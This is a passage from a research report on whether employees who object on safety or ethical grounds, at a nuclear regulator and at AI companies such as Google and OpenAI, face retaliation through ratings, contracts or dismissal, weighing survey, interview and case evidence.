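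The figures for differing professional opinions are even less reliable. The NRC blacked them out, but *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) includes a leaked copy of the page. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the agency, inferred from percentages such as 11% and 22% that nine people had answered the first survey. In the second survey, every answer was either 0% or 100%, as one would expect from a single respondent. When he appealed the redactions, the NRC replied that so few people had filed these opinions that readers might work out who had said what.

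A small survey can also mislead because of who answers it. *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a blog post that defends the programme, argues that unhappy people are the most likely to respond. Suppose 40 people filed objections and 10 of them received a worse review as a result. If eight of those 10 answer the survey but only six of the other 30 do, 57% of respondents will report a penalty, although the true share is 25%. A survey could also understate the share, since the people with the worst experiences may have left. Of the departing employees who answered an exit survey between January 2014 and March 2017, 7% gave fear of reprisal as one reason for leaving.

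According to the same blog post, some filers may have been mistaken about the motive, because an employee who loses an argument may blame it for every later slight. But the blogger also thought managers might be harsher on objectors in appraisals, perhaps without realising it. The agency's spokesman pointed to a division chief who had filed an objection and kept his management job, which shows only that objecting doesn't always end a career.

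In the second survey, a smaller share of filers said their ratings had suffered. The response rate had also fallen, so the drop may not reflect an improvement. The Office of Enforcement warned readers not to generalise from either survey or dismiss what the filers had reported.

### What their colleagues believed

Surveys of the whole agency had far more respondents. In 2015, when 70% of staff responded, 77% said it was mostly safe to speak up, compared with 45% in 1998. Most of the improvement came before 2009. About a third thought that filing a formal objection hurt a person's career, and about half didn't know whether it did. Roughly 15% said they would not use the formal procedures, and 82% of those (about 12% of all respondents) gave fear of negative consequences as a reason.

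Also in 2015, one employee in five had heard, within the past year, of someone whose supervisor reacted badly to a differing view. This figure measures how many employees had heard of such an incident, not the share of objectors or staff who had experienced one. The response rate in a 2017 survey suggests that the agency then had roughly 3,200 employees. At that size, about 21 incidents could produce the 2015 figure if 30 colleagues heard about each one and nobody heard about more than one.

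Twenty-one incidents a year would still be far more than the number of formal complaints. The Office of Enforcement found that staff had made perhaps five reports of reprisal in three years. The agency uses "reprisal" to mean harassment by co-workers as well as retaliation by managers. By comparison, employees made about 30 complaints a year under the agency's policy on harassment related to sex, race and similar characteristics.

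Either reprisal for dissent was rare or people didn't report it. Underreporting is plausible, because an employee who thinks her manager has punished one complaint has a reason not to make another. The harassment policy also did not cover people who had suffered reprisals for a technical objection, and no other procedure existed specifically for them. The number of complaints at an AI company would be equally hard to interpret if staff had nowhere obvious to complain.

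The agency has historically treated it as a possible matter for a nuclear plant's management when at least 20% of workers say they fear retaliation for raising concerns. Surveys of the agency's own staff found about the same percentage. Lochbaum concluded that the agency had a "chilled work environment", and he was probably right by the agency's own definition, which requires only that several people perceive reprisal. The Office of Enforcement concluded more cautiously that the data did not establish that reprisal was pervasive or that the whole workplace was chilled.

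Its study listed nine possible responses. By 2019 the agency was acting on seven of them, according to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. These included training, a month-long publicity campaign and a way to investigate complaints of retaliation. The two it left out were an annual award for people who support open discussion and a panel that would have advised managers on proposed personnel actions before they took effect.

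The panel was the proposal most directly concerned with ratings. In one of the study's examples, a supervisor wants to lower an employee's communication rating because her non-concurrence was badly written. The panel would ask whether her other writing had also got worse. If it had, the supervisor could base the rating on that writing; otherwise, the panel would advise against lowering it. This is a simple test for pretext that compares the non-concurrence with the employee's own other work instead of comparing her with a coworker. Several members of the group that discussed the nine ideas thought the panel unnecessary.

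### What happens to whistleblowers

The NRC's objectors stayed inside official channels. Whistleblowers often go outside them, and their fates look much worse.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that employee was fired, quit under duress, or had their responsibilities changed significantly. This figure has no comparison group, and employees can lose their jobs after a fraud even if they never reported it, as thousands did when Enron collapsed in 2001. The figure also excludes employees who reported anonymously, who are harder to retaliate against.

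A newer dataset covers a wider range of wrongdoing. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and about a fifth of them concerned safety violations. In each range below, the lower figure counts only the cases where the outcome is known to have occurred, and the upper figure also counts those where the sources are unclear.

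| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career harmed | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career helped | 17–30% |

With only 30 cases, chance makes the results much more uncertain than these ranges show. At the lower figure of 17 out of 30, the usual 95% confidence interval for the retaliation rate among similar whistleblowers is about 39% to 73%.

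The share of whistleblowers whose careers benefited is surprisingly high, but it should give employees little reassurance. Beri and Baker's example is Erin Brockovich, who exposed a gas and electricity company, received $2.5 million from the settlement and later became a well-known campaigner. But she never worked for the company, so it couldn't dismiss her or lower her performance rating.

### How famous cases exaggerate retaliation

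Lists of notable whistleblowers leave out most people who raise concerns. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases and includes only people who succeeded in exposing something. An engineer whose manager listens and fixes the fault never appears on such a list, because her case isn't newsworthy.

Retaliation can also lead an employee to make a case public, because someone dismissed after raising a concern internally has more reason to call a journalist and less to lose by it. Half of the whistleblowers in the sample first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it.

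An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 1,000 employees raise a serious concern internally, and managers retaliate against 100 of them. If 20% of those 100 go public but only 2% of the other 900 do, 20 of the 38 public cases, or 53%, will involve retaliation. A true rate of 10% would then look nearly as high as the rate in Beri and Baker's sample. The real rates of going public are unknown, so the 10% is only illustrative, but the sample still can't show that a tester at an AI company has a 60% chance of suffering retaliation if she objects to a launch.

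The public cases are better evidence of what retaliation looks like once a dispute escalates. Harassment was at least as common as unjust dismissal, which suggests that counting only dismissals would miss much of the harm. The cases may also be a fair guide for safety staff who are thinking of going to the press, since people who do that are much more like those in the sample than people who write a critical comment on an internal memo. But most of the cases predate current AI companies and the legal protections that now apply to some of their staff.

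### Whether objectors were different to begin with

The NRC's filers were unusually senior. Of the 17 whom the auditors interviewed, 11 were at or above the top grade of the ordinary pay scale. Senior people may feel safer objecting, or the agency may simply give them more documents worth objecting to. Either way, comparing them with the average employee would be unfair. Also, if an engineer gets the highest possible score in an exceptionally good year, her next score can only be the same or lower, whether or not she files an objection.

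Bad relations can also come before the objection. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample appeared to be motivated partly by a grudge. Some of those grudges may have come from retaliation after a first warning, but others may have been older. If a manager and an employee have disliked each other for years, a file that starts with the employee's warning will make it look like the cause of everything that followed. A grudge doesn't make the warning false, and most of those with grudges also seemed to have moral motives.

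Comparing changes in ratings would partly solve these problems. A company could match everyone who formally objected to a launch with colleagues in similar jobs who had similar ratings over the previous two years, then see whose ratings fell afterwards. This would account for seniority and for the tendency of very high scores to drop, but not for a quarrel that began a month before the objection and had not yet affected any rating.

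An AI company has the records to test whether objecting lowers staff ratings, but it may not have enough objectors. Suppose ratings normally fall for 15% of comparable staff each year, and objecting doubles that to 30%. With good figures for everyone else, the company would need about 52 objectors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lochbaum estimates that the NRC receives fewer than a dozen differing professional opinions a year, so even the NRC would need more than four years to collect 52.

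## Surveys, interviews and contracts inside AI companies

AI companies don't publish the records that would show whether objecting lowers an employee's performance rating, so researchers have mostly asked staff what happens when they object. Interviews can reveal pressures that personnel files wouldn't record. Contracts are firmer evidence, because anyone who obtains one can read the terms. Some AI companies have used contracts that forbid former staff to criticise them, which also reduces the number of people who can answer researchers' questions.

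### Three interview studies

The most detailed interviews are with staff in "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on problems such as unfair or unaccountable systems. They count as safety staff in this report, though the studies contain little about catastrophic risks.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed people in engineering, law, policy, product management and other functions. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, spoke mainly to current and former ethics staff at technology companies. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers of all kinds whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system and, if so, what they did next.

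| Study | Who took part | When | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations | Late 2019 | Left out staff who only did research |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, four of them outside responsible AI | Around 2022 | Contacted more than 150 people, so at most one in six took part |
| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey respondents, 21 of whom also gave interviews | May to August 2022 | Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time |

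Many people Ali and colleagues contacted declined to take part because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. The people who declined may have had worse experiences than those who took part, or little to report.

Small samples like these are much better at showing that something happens than at showing how often it happens. If a problem affected one employee in ten, a random sample of 25 would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them. But these samples weren't random, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Widder and colleagues accept that their results can't show how common any concern is.

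The interviews are also old. Rakova and colleagues finished theirs three years before ChatGPT's release, and AI companies have since grown much larger and hired many more safety staff.

### Work that reviews don't count

Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had no good way to measure the effect of their work. Their companies usually judged them on work that brought in revenue, and those on product teams often had to express their results as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left. Some thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than having none.

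Eleven of the 26 interviewees did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go into use. The company evidently valued what they found, but an evaluator using the ordinary form would have had nowhere to record it, so an employee in this position can get a low rating even if nobody dislikes her message.

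Interviewees in the study by Ali and colleagues described a similar problem with "North Star" metrics, the main numbers a company tries to increase. James (a pseudonym), an intern at a large technology company, worked on whether to slow some activity on its platform to prevent harm. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the activity alone than by slowing it, and he never saw evidence that strong during his internship. If the company didn't require equally strong evidence before it increased activity, it was discounting his team's findings. But this is one intern's account, and he may not have known what evidence the product teams had to provide.

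Launch dates made matters worse. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said product teams felt they had no time for her suggestions, though they weren't hostile to them. Teams also tended to consult ethics staff late, for instance after they had trained a model. A warning at that stage is hardest to act on, and the person who raises it looks like the cause of the delay. Several interviewees said consultations at the design stage went much better.

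Product managers had reasonable complaints too. When one interviewee recommended tools for measuring a model's fairness, engineers asked him whether they should aim for 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor research provided a target, so engineers had no clear standard to meet.

Some companies worked differently. A few of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said responsible AI was an explicit part of their paid job. A minority of those Ali and colleagues interviewed described compulsory assessments at the start of a project, after which a committee had to approve sensitive uses. Most of the people who described this arrangement liked it.

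### Persuasion and reorganisations

Ethics staff who couldn't order a change had to persuade people to make it. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, found out which team members had the most influence before he presented his results. Ayesha, another doctoral student, worried about messaging engineers too often.

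An engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues objected to a project on facial identification, which works out who is in a picture, because he expected biased results and surveillance. He persuaded his managers to switch to facial verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, by arguing that the team had too few people for the harder task. A manager who hears only that a project lacks staff may revive it after hiring more people, and a researcher who searches the company's records for ethical objections might miss this one.

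Persuasion depends on people knowing each other, and frequent reorganisations break up those relationships. James had three different bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. A new manager also usually doesn't know a tester's record, so he may weigh the tester's warning by what he believes about safety staff in general.

Several people told Rakova et al. that colleagues listened to their concerns because they were senior. One volunteer, a data scientist, had ethical concerns but said that more senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny.

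Some managers may never hear from safety staff. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director, Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said the company was well managed and so rarely had ethical problems, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racially biased algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. With so few replies, the true share of managers who have heard of such a team could be from under 1% to 64%, so this evidence is little more than anecdotal.

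### How much the objection asks for

Widder and colleagues sorted concerns by how much of the company's business they called into question. Some engineers wanted to fix a bug, while others objected to a feature, a whole product or the company's purpose. Concerns that threatened established goals were harder to resolve.

One engineer's experiences show the difference. When he reported a fault in a safety simulation for construction cranes, his colleagues enthusiastically investigated and found a data-entry error. On another project, he objected to a feature that rounded off the locations of houses and could have wrongly denied people flood insurance. He suggested that the software flag borderline cases for further checks. The client told him she didn't care, and he resigned after his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work.

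This comes closer to a controlled comparison than most testimony, because the same person raised both concerns. But the projects and the people who heard him were different, and several accidents had already made everyone nervous about cranes. The comparison still suggests that a company's good record of fixing reported bugs is weak evidence of how it would treat a tester who says it shouldn't release a model at all.

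Employees may see no point in objecting to their company's whole business. An engineer at a payday lender told the researchers that he couldn't really raise his concern, because he would have been asking the founders to shut the company down. AI researchers who think nobody should build more powerful AI systems face the same difficulty at a company whose purpose is to build them.

Large objections can also succeed. An engineer who worked on hospital software refused to take part in a rushed update he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline him or fire him. The managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. People with savings or no dependants found it easier to take such risks. One interviewee said that Indian engineers on American work visas who lose their jobs often have little time to find another before they must leave the country.

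Some respondents found it harder to object because their boss was friendly, and one interviewee said that working remotely made him care less what his manager thought. Surveys of whether staff like their managers may therefore be a poor measure of whether staff would warn those managers about a problem.

### Who carries the risk

Ali and colleagues conclude that companies leave individuals to carry the risk of raising ethical problems. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer. He left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem around a launch and then have to become a whistleblower without protection. Sam also said it was risky to argue loudly for slowing down.

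These accounts are good evidence that staff felt exposed but weaker evidence of retaliation, because the interviewees mostly described pressure and harm they expected, not penalties an evaluator had imposed. Dave's fear still harmed his employer, which lost the person most likely to notice the next problem.

Many interviewees thought that people from minority backgrounds faced more of this pressure. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that the people most committed to the work tended to come from marginalised groups, and that some of the hostility she met reminded her of racist and misogynist internet forums. Many also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported in 2020. Because they cited the same case, their agreement adds little independent evidence.

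Evaluators may react more harshly to an objection from a Black woman, or Black women may object more often because they notice more of the harm. Objecting more often would lead to more penalties even if evaluators treated everyone alike. If each objection carried a 10% chance of a penalty, someone who objected four times in a year would have a 34% chance of being penalized at least once. Interviews can't easily separate these explanations, because they don't show how evaluators would have reacted to the same words from somebody else.

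The kind of evidence a company accepts can also put people from minority backgrounds at a disadvantage. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that AI ethics gives numbers so much authority that it undermines complaints based on personal experience. A woman who recognises a chatbot's reply as typical of an abusive partner may have no score to support her warning. But numbers can also protect her if she can turn her complaint into a test that anyone can repeat.

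### What staff said in 2025 and 2026

There is little newer research on the subject. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 software developers by scholars at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half said they had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. A company that receives few objections therefore can't assume that its staff have few concerns. But developers may feel regret only after it is too late to object, and most developers aren't safety staff.

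*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found that workers at AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of what they were doing. Workers can have such concerns without expecting a penalty for raising them, so it is more useful to ask whether they trust the channels their employers provide.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, has asked insiders about their companies' internal reporting systems. It said in 2025 that many current and former employees didn't know, understand or trust these systems. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another didn't expect to lose their job for using an official channel, but expected subtle, indirect consequences.

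That second expectation is plausible because people who objected in the experiments on challengers got lower ratings and less freedom. It would be hard to confirm, because an employee who gets a duller project after a complaint has no dismissal letter to show a court. AIWI didn't say how many insiders it had interviewed, and people who already distrust their employer are probably more likely to speak to a whistleblowing charity. AIWI had a fairly good impression of at least one company's system.

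Staff can't easily check these fears against a written policy. When AIWI spoke to the insiders, five of the six companies it was following hadn't published one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it kept its policy private because it applied only to employees. Publishing a policy doesn't guarantee that staff will trust it. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

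AIWI has designed a survey that could provide better figures, and Coventry University's ethics board has approved it. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI can answer questions about what stops them from speaking up and how their company evaluates concerns. AIWI has promised a report, but its survey page gives no results or response rate.

The response rate may be hard to calculate even after the report appears, since the survey is open to people through a public web page and nobody knows how many saw the invitation. The answers are also harder to check because, to protect respondents, every question is optional, including which company they work for. AIWI tells respondents it collects no metadata, but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors. A cautious employee might notice the contradiction and decide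 not to answer.

### What anonymous sources can establish

AIWI has also published 22 cases, chosen from more than 70 it reviewed. Six are about named people, some from companies such as Facebook and Tesla, and 16 are about insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists, mostly between March 2025 and February 2026. All six named people tried internal channels first, and in each case the company later changed something. But like other lists of well-known whistleblowers, this one probably leaves out most people whose warnings changed nothing.

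AIWI relied on public sources and didn't contact the companies. It is also inconsistent about how much influence the insiders had. For example, it says one case influenced California's AI whistleblower law, but later says the direct link is unknown.

Anonymous testimony is most convincing when readers don't have to trust the source. One of AIWI's cases is based on a 200-page internal document in which Meta permitted its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. A journalist can examine the document whatever the leaker's motives. In another case, more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for xAI said that its chatbot had produced sexual material involving children. Their accounts are harder to dismiss than a single person's if they each saw the material themselves and didn't just hear about it from each other.

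Anonymity works much better for reporting a dangerous product than for showing that an evaluator marked somebody down. A journalist would need the employee's earlier ratings, the date and content of her warning, and evidence of how a comparable colleague was treated. On a safety team of ten people, her manager could identify her from those details. Public reports may therefore contain plenty of evidence about dangerous products and very little about subtle penalties, even if such penalties are common.

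Insiders also have reason to doubt that they will stay anonymous. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents, and to identify which employees had access to the information. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five. Those companies may have more to hide, or more staff who talk to journalists.

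### OpenAI's leaving terms and the "Right to Warn"

A non-disparagement agreement is broader than a non-disclosure agreement because it can forbid criticism that reveals no confidential information. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign one, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. This was much harsher than the usual rule that people who leave early forfeit stock they haven't yet earned.

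Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign when he left in 2024. According to AIWI, he risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI also cites an online post claiming that more than 500 former employees were under such terms for life, and that only five were publicly known to have been released.

OpenAI's terms for departing employees don't look like retaliation in the strict sense, since the company seems to have offered them to leavers generally and not only to objectors. In practice, though, they burdened only people who had criticisms to make. They also distorted the evidence about the company. If several hundred former employees couldn't criticise OpenAI without risking most of their savings, their silence isn't evidence of how it treated them. Those who did speak up were disproportionately people who could afford the loss or were unusually determined.

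After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it hadn't cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

Thirteen people then signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn", which asked AI companies to protect employees who raise concerns about risks. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* reports that 11 of them were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. They wanted a way to report risks anonymously to company boards, regulators and independent organisations.

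AIWI names seven of the signatories and lists only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, as a current employee. Fear of retaliation could explain this, but current employees may also have kept quiet out of loyalty or because they disagreed with the letter.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two years later, a similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in London. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* quotes her as saying she could not, in principle, criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that people were "scared of retaliation".

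The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned over military work that month, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it permanently forbade any criticism and made no exception for legally protected disclosures. He had complained about the clause in September through a formal protected disclosure, but said nothing changed.

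Current staff in Britain then checked their contracts, and some found the same wording. The Washington Post confirmed the clause by reading one of the contracts, and interviewed two employees who asked to remain anonymous. The account of how colleagues felt relies on those two employees, although dozens of staff had also joined a discussion of the clause on an internal messaging platform, some with an emoji that read "1984".

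British law limits such clauses. As IBTimes UK explains, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 cancels any part of a worker's agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a failure such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A tester who revealed that her company had hidden evidence of a dangerous fault would have a good chance of qualifying. A researcher who said only that Google should not sell AI to armies might not, because he would be giving an opinion about a lawful decision.

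Even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet. If a former employee thinks there is a 5% chance that criticising the company would lead to a legal dispute costing her £200,000, her expected cost is £10,000, while most of the benefit of her warning goes to other people. One DeepMind employee said that if the company couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be intimidation. The company may instead have reused old contract wording without much thought, as large companies often do, but staff may feel intimidated either way.

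On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson added on 3 November that Google had recently removed the post-employment part from new staff's contracts. Current employees want the same change to their own contracts, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the technology site Spider's Web, points out that promising not to use a clause isn't the same as deleting it, and that employees who criticise their company aren't automatically impartial and may misjudge a risk.

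Google conceded less than OpenAI, which released most former staff from their agreements. New staff at DeepMind still can't disparage the company while they work there, which is when a public warning about an unreleased model would be most useful. Google did not say exactly when it changed the terms for new staff, so the protest may not have caused the change.

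## Disputes over what researchers may publish, at Google and OpenAI

The contract clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind restrict what people may say after they leave. Publication review limits what outsiders learn from researchers who still work at a company. Internal reviewers check a paper for trade secrets before it goes to a journal or conference, and sometimes judge its quality too.

When a company refuses to let a researcher publish a paper, the finding stays private and she has one fewer paper to show when her manager rates her. Other employers can't see the work either. Companies rarely explain refusals in public, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a paper was weak or just unwelcome. Two disputes at Google produced enough documents to examine that question.

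### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with colleagues inside and outside the company. The paper covers environmental damage, bias and other risks of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the two main documents: an email Gebru sent to an internal group for women and their allies, and an email Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, sent to staff after she had gone.

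Dean wrote that Google required two weeks for review, but that the reviewers received the paper one day before its deadline and the authors submitted it to the conference without waiting for the reviewers' feedback. Gebru wrote that she had told the press and policy staff about the paper before she started writing, and that in two months they had only asked for updates. She had also sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Both accounts could be true, since telling staff about a paper isn't the same as formally submitting it for review.

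In November, at a meeting called at a few hours' notice, Gebru's manager's manager told her to retract the paper by the 27th. According to AIWI, she could instead remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and what she could change. She learned that her manager could read her a confidential document, but she couldn't know who had written it. She says she replied in detail and nobody engaged with her reply.

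Gebru then set conditions for staying. Dean said she wanted to know everyone he had consulted and exactly what they had said, and that she would otherwise agree on an end date and leave. On 2 December she tweeted that Google had fired her. Dean told staff that Google had accepted her resignation. Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper* quotes her as saying that she hadn't resigned and had planned to respond after her holiday. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google cut off her email account before she returned.

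Whether she resigned matters less than it might seem, because an employee who offers to negotiate a leaving date hasn't agreed to leave at once. Google still chose to end her employment immediately. It reportedly told her that her email to the women's group was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

More than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest by 4 December, according to MIT Technology Review. Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020) quotes a BBC report from four days later that put the total at over 4,500, including people outside Google. The letter is good evidence that many staff distrusted the decision, but few of the signatories can have seen the confidential feedback, so it is weak evidence of why Google made it.

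### Margaret Mitchell and Google's changes

Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team with Gebru and signed the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google dismissed her in February 2021. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* attributes both women's departures to the dispute over the review, but Google said it dismissed Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct and security policies, partly by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly used a program to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

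If that is right, Mitchell's dissent and her alleged breach were almost the same act. There is no public case of a manager who copied similar files for reasons unrelated to a dispute, so her treatment can't be compared with one. Google may have enforced its rules consistently, or it may have looked closely at her account only because she had taken Gebru's side.

The same day, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure. It didn't publish the findings, but it promised new procedures for sensitive departures, said it would review how it approved papers, and tied senior executives' performance evaluations partly to diversity goals. The last change addressed a complaint from Gebru, who had written that women made up 39% of one manager's hires, compared with about 14% in the wider organisation, and that he had "zero incentive" to hire more women.

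### Quality, conclusions or the critic

Google's official explanation was that the paper wasn't good enough. Dean said it discussed the environmental impact of large models without covering later work on efficiency, and bias without covering recent work on reducing it. A fair reviewer might make these criticisms, but authors can normally add missing references in an afternoon, and Gebru had asked what she could change. Taking the Google authors' names off the paper would have separated the company from the conclusions without adding the missing references.

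The conference later accepted the paper, according to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), so outside experts thought it worth publishing. Dean may still have been right about the references, because the authors may have revised the paper and companies can set a higher standard than conferences do. His complaint about the deadline is harder to assess. Lateness was probably a pretext if Google routinely let other late papers through, but only Google has the records that would show whether it did.

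The paper's unwelcome conclusion is a plausible motive for Google's objections because large language models were already commercially important. Fortune (2020) noted that they helped to run search engines, Google's main business. Both faults Dean named also fit this motive, since he thought each made the models look worse than they were. One could test this explanation by checking whether Google's reviewers ever asked for an enthusiastic paper to cite more research on harms.

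Two points weaken this explanation. Dean said that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors. And VentureBeat's *In firing Timnit Gebru, Google puts commercial interests ahead of ethics*, based on a draft of the paper, describes the paper's subject as well-understood problems with models that several companies used. Google had less to gain from suppressing a warning that others had already given. But a familiar criticism can be more embarrassing when it comes from a company's own experts.

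Neither the quality of the paper nor its conclusion fully explains why Gebru lost her job. Mitchell, one of her four co-authors at Google, kept her job for another eleven weeks. Unlike her co-authors, Gebru had set conditions and had emailed hundreds of colleagues to tell them that their diversity work was pointless. A company might dismiss any manager who did that. Fortune (2020) also reported that the US labour board had just accused Google, in a case about other employees, of dismissing staff to suppress workplace activism. That suggests Google might have reacted badly to a White man who sent a similar email about something else.

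Mitchell is White and Gebru is Black, but they differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show what part race played. Gebru thought it mattered a great deal. She asked whether secret feedback through the human resources department was standard or only happened to "people like me". She also wrote that leaders became upset with people who advocated for under-represented groups and then didn't want to give them good ratings in calibration. This is rare testimony about calibration from someone who managed staff at an AI company. The penalty she described resembles the one Hekman and colleagues found for women and non-White managers who promoted diversity, though she gave no example of a lowered rating.

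Google's instruction to remove its employees' names suggests that the company blocked the paper at least partly because of its conclusions. Google's explanation of Gebru's departure and the timing suggest that she lost her job mostly because of how she fought that decision. Her race and sex may have affected how her managers interpreted her anger, or how little explanation they thought they owed her, but the documents can't show this.

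### A technical dissenter in the same division

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager in Google's research division, had a dispute unrelated to diversity. His team tested a Google method that used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to arrange the components of a computer chip. In an April 2020 paper, Google researchers, including Dean, called the method's layouts "superhuman" or comparable to human work. They published a version of the paper in the journal *Nature* in June 2021.

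Chatterjee (2023) gives his side in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, which he swore to under penalty of perjury but which is still one party's account. His team found that simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the promising ones, did as well as Google's method or better. In an earlier comparison with commercial tools, Google's method had come first in 13 of 20 tests. Chatterjee objected that the 13 wins came from eight different versions of the method, and that the researchers had counted one rival tool's crashed runs, about a third of its total, as losses.

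His objection about the eight versions is strong. Suppose eight versions compete with two commercial tools and a human designer, and all eleven are equally good. One of the eight would come first in 8 of every 11 tests on average, or about 15 of 20, so 13 wins wouldn't show that the method was better. This calculation overstates the advantage somewhat, because versions of one method tend to do well or badly on the same tests.

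In November 2020 Chatterjee sent senior managers a memo saying the main claim was untrue and might mislead a company that was negotiating a $120 million cloud contract with Google. Two recipients accused him of undermining colleagues. Eli Collins, a vice-president, defended him as "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling. The managers agreed to a further study to reconcile the two teams' results, which Chatterjee says confirmed his.

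Five months after the memo, Collins gave him a written warning for "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". It said that his rating and pay would suffer and that he couldn't be promoted in that year's cycle. Companies rarely put such a link between an employee's criticism and his pay in writing. The warning shows that what Chatterjee said about the research cost him money, although Google could reply that it punished him for accusing colleagues of fraud without proof, not for disputing their results. Chatterjee says he had proof. He also denies the warning's claim that he called the project a "train wreck".

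Chatterjee then helped to write a paper reporting the unfavourable comparisons. Google appointed a committee to consider it, but the chair was under Dean in the management chain, and Dean was an author of the work being challenged. In March 2022 the committee refused permission to publish it. Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Google's chief executive and the board of its parent company, and Google dismissed him. His complaint dates the dismissal to 23 May, which can't be right because he had sued on 6 May. Bloomberg News' *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) puts it in March.

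Google told reporters that the researcher was "terminated with cause" and that the paper didn't meet its standards for publication, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the *Nature* paper, called his complaints a campaign of misinformation.

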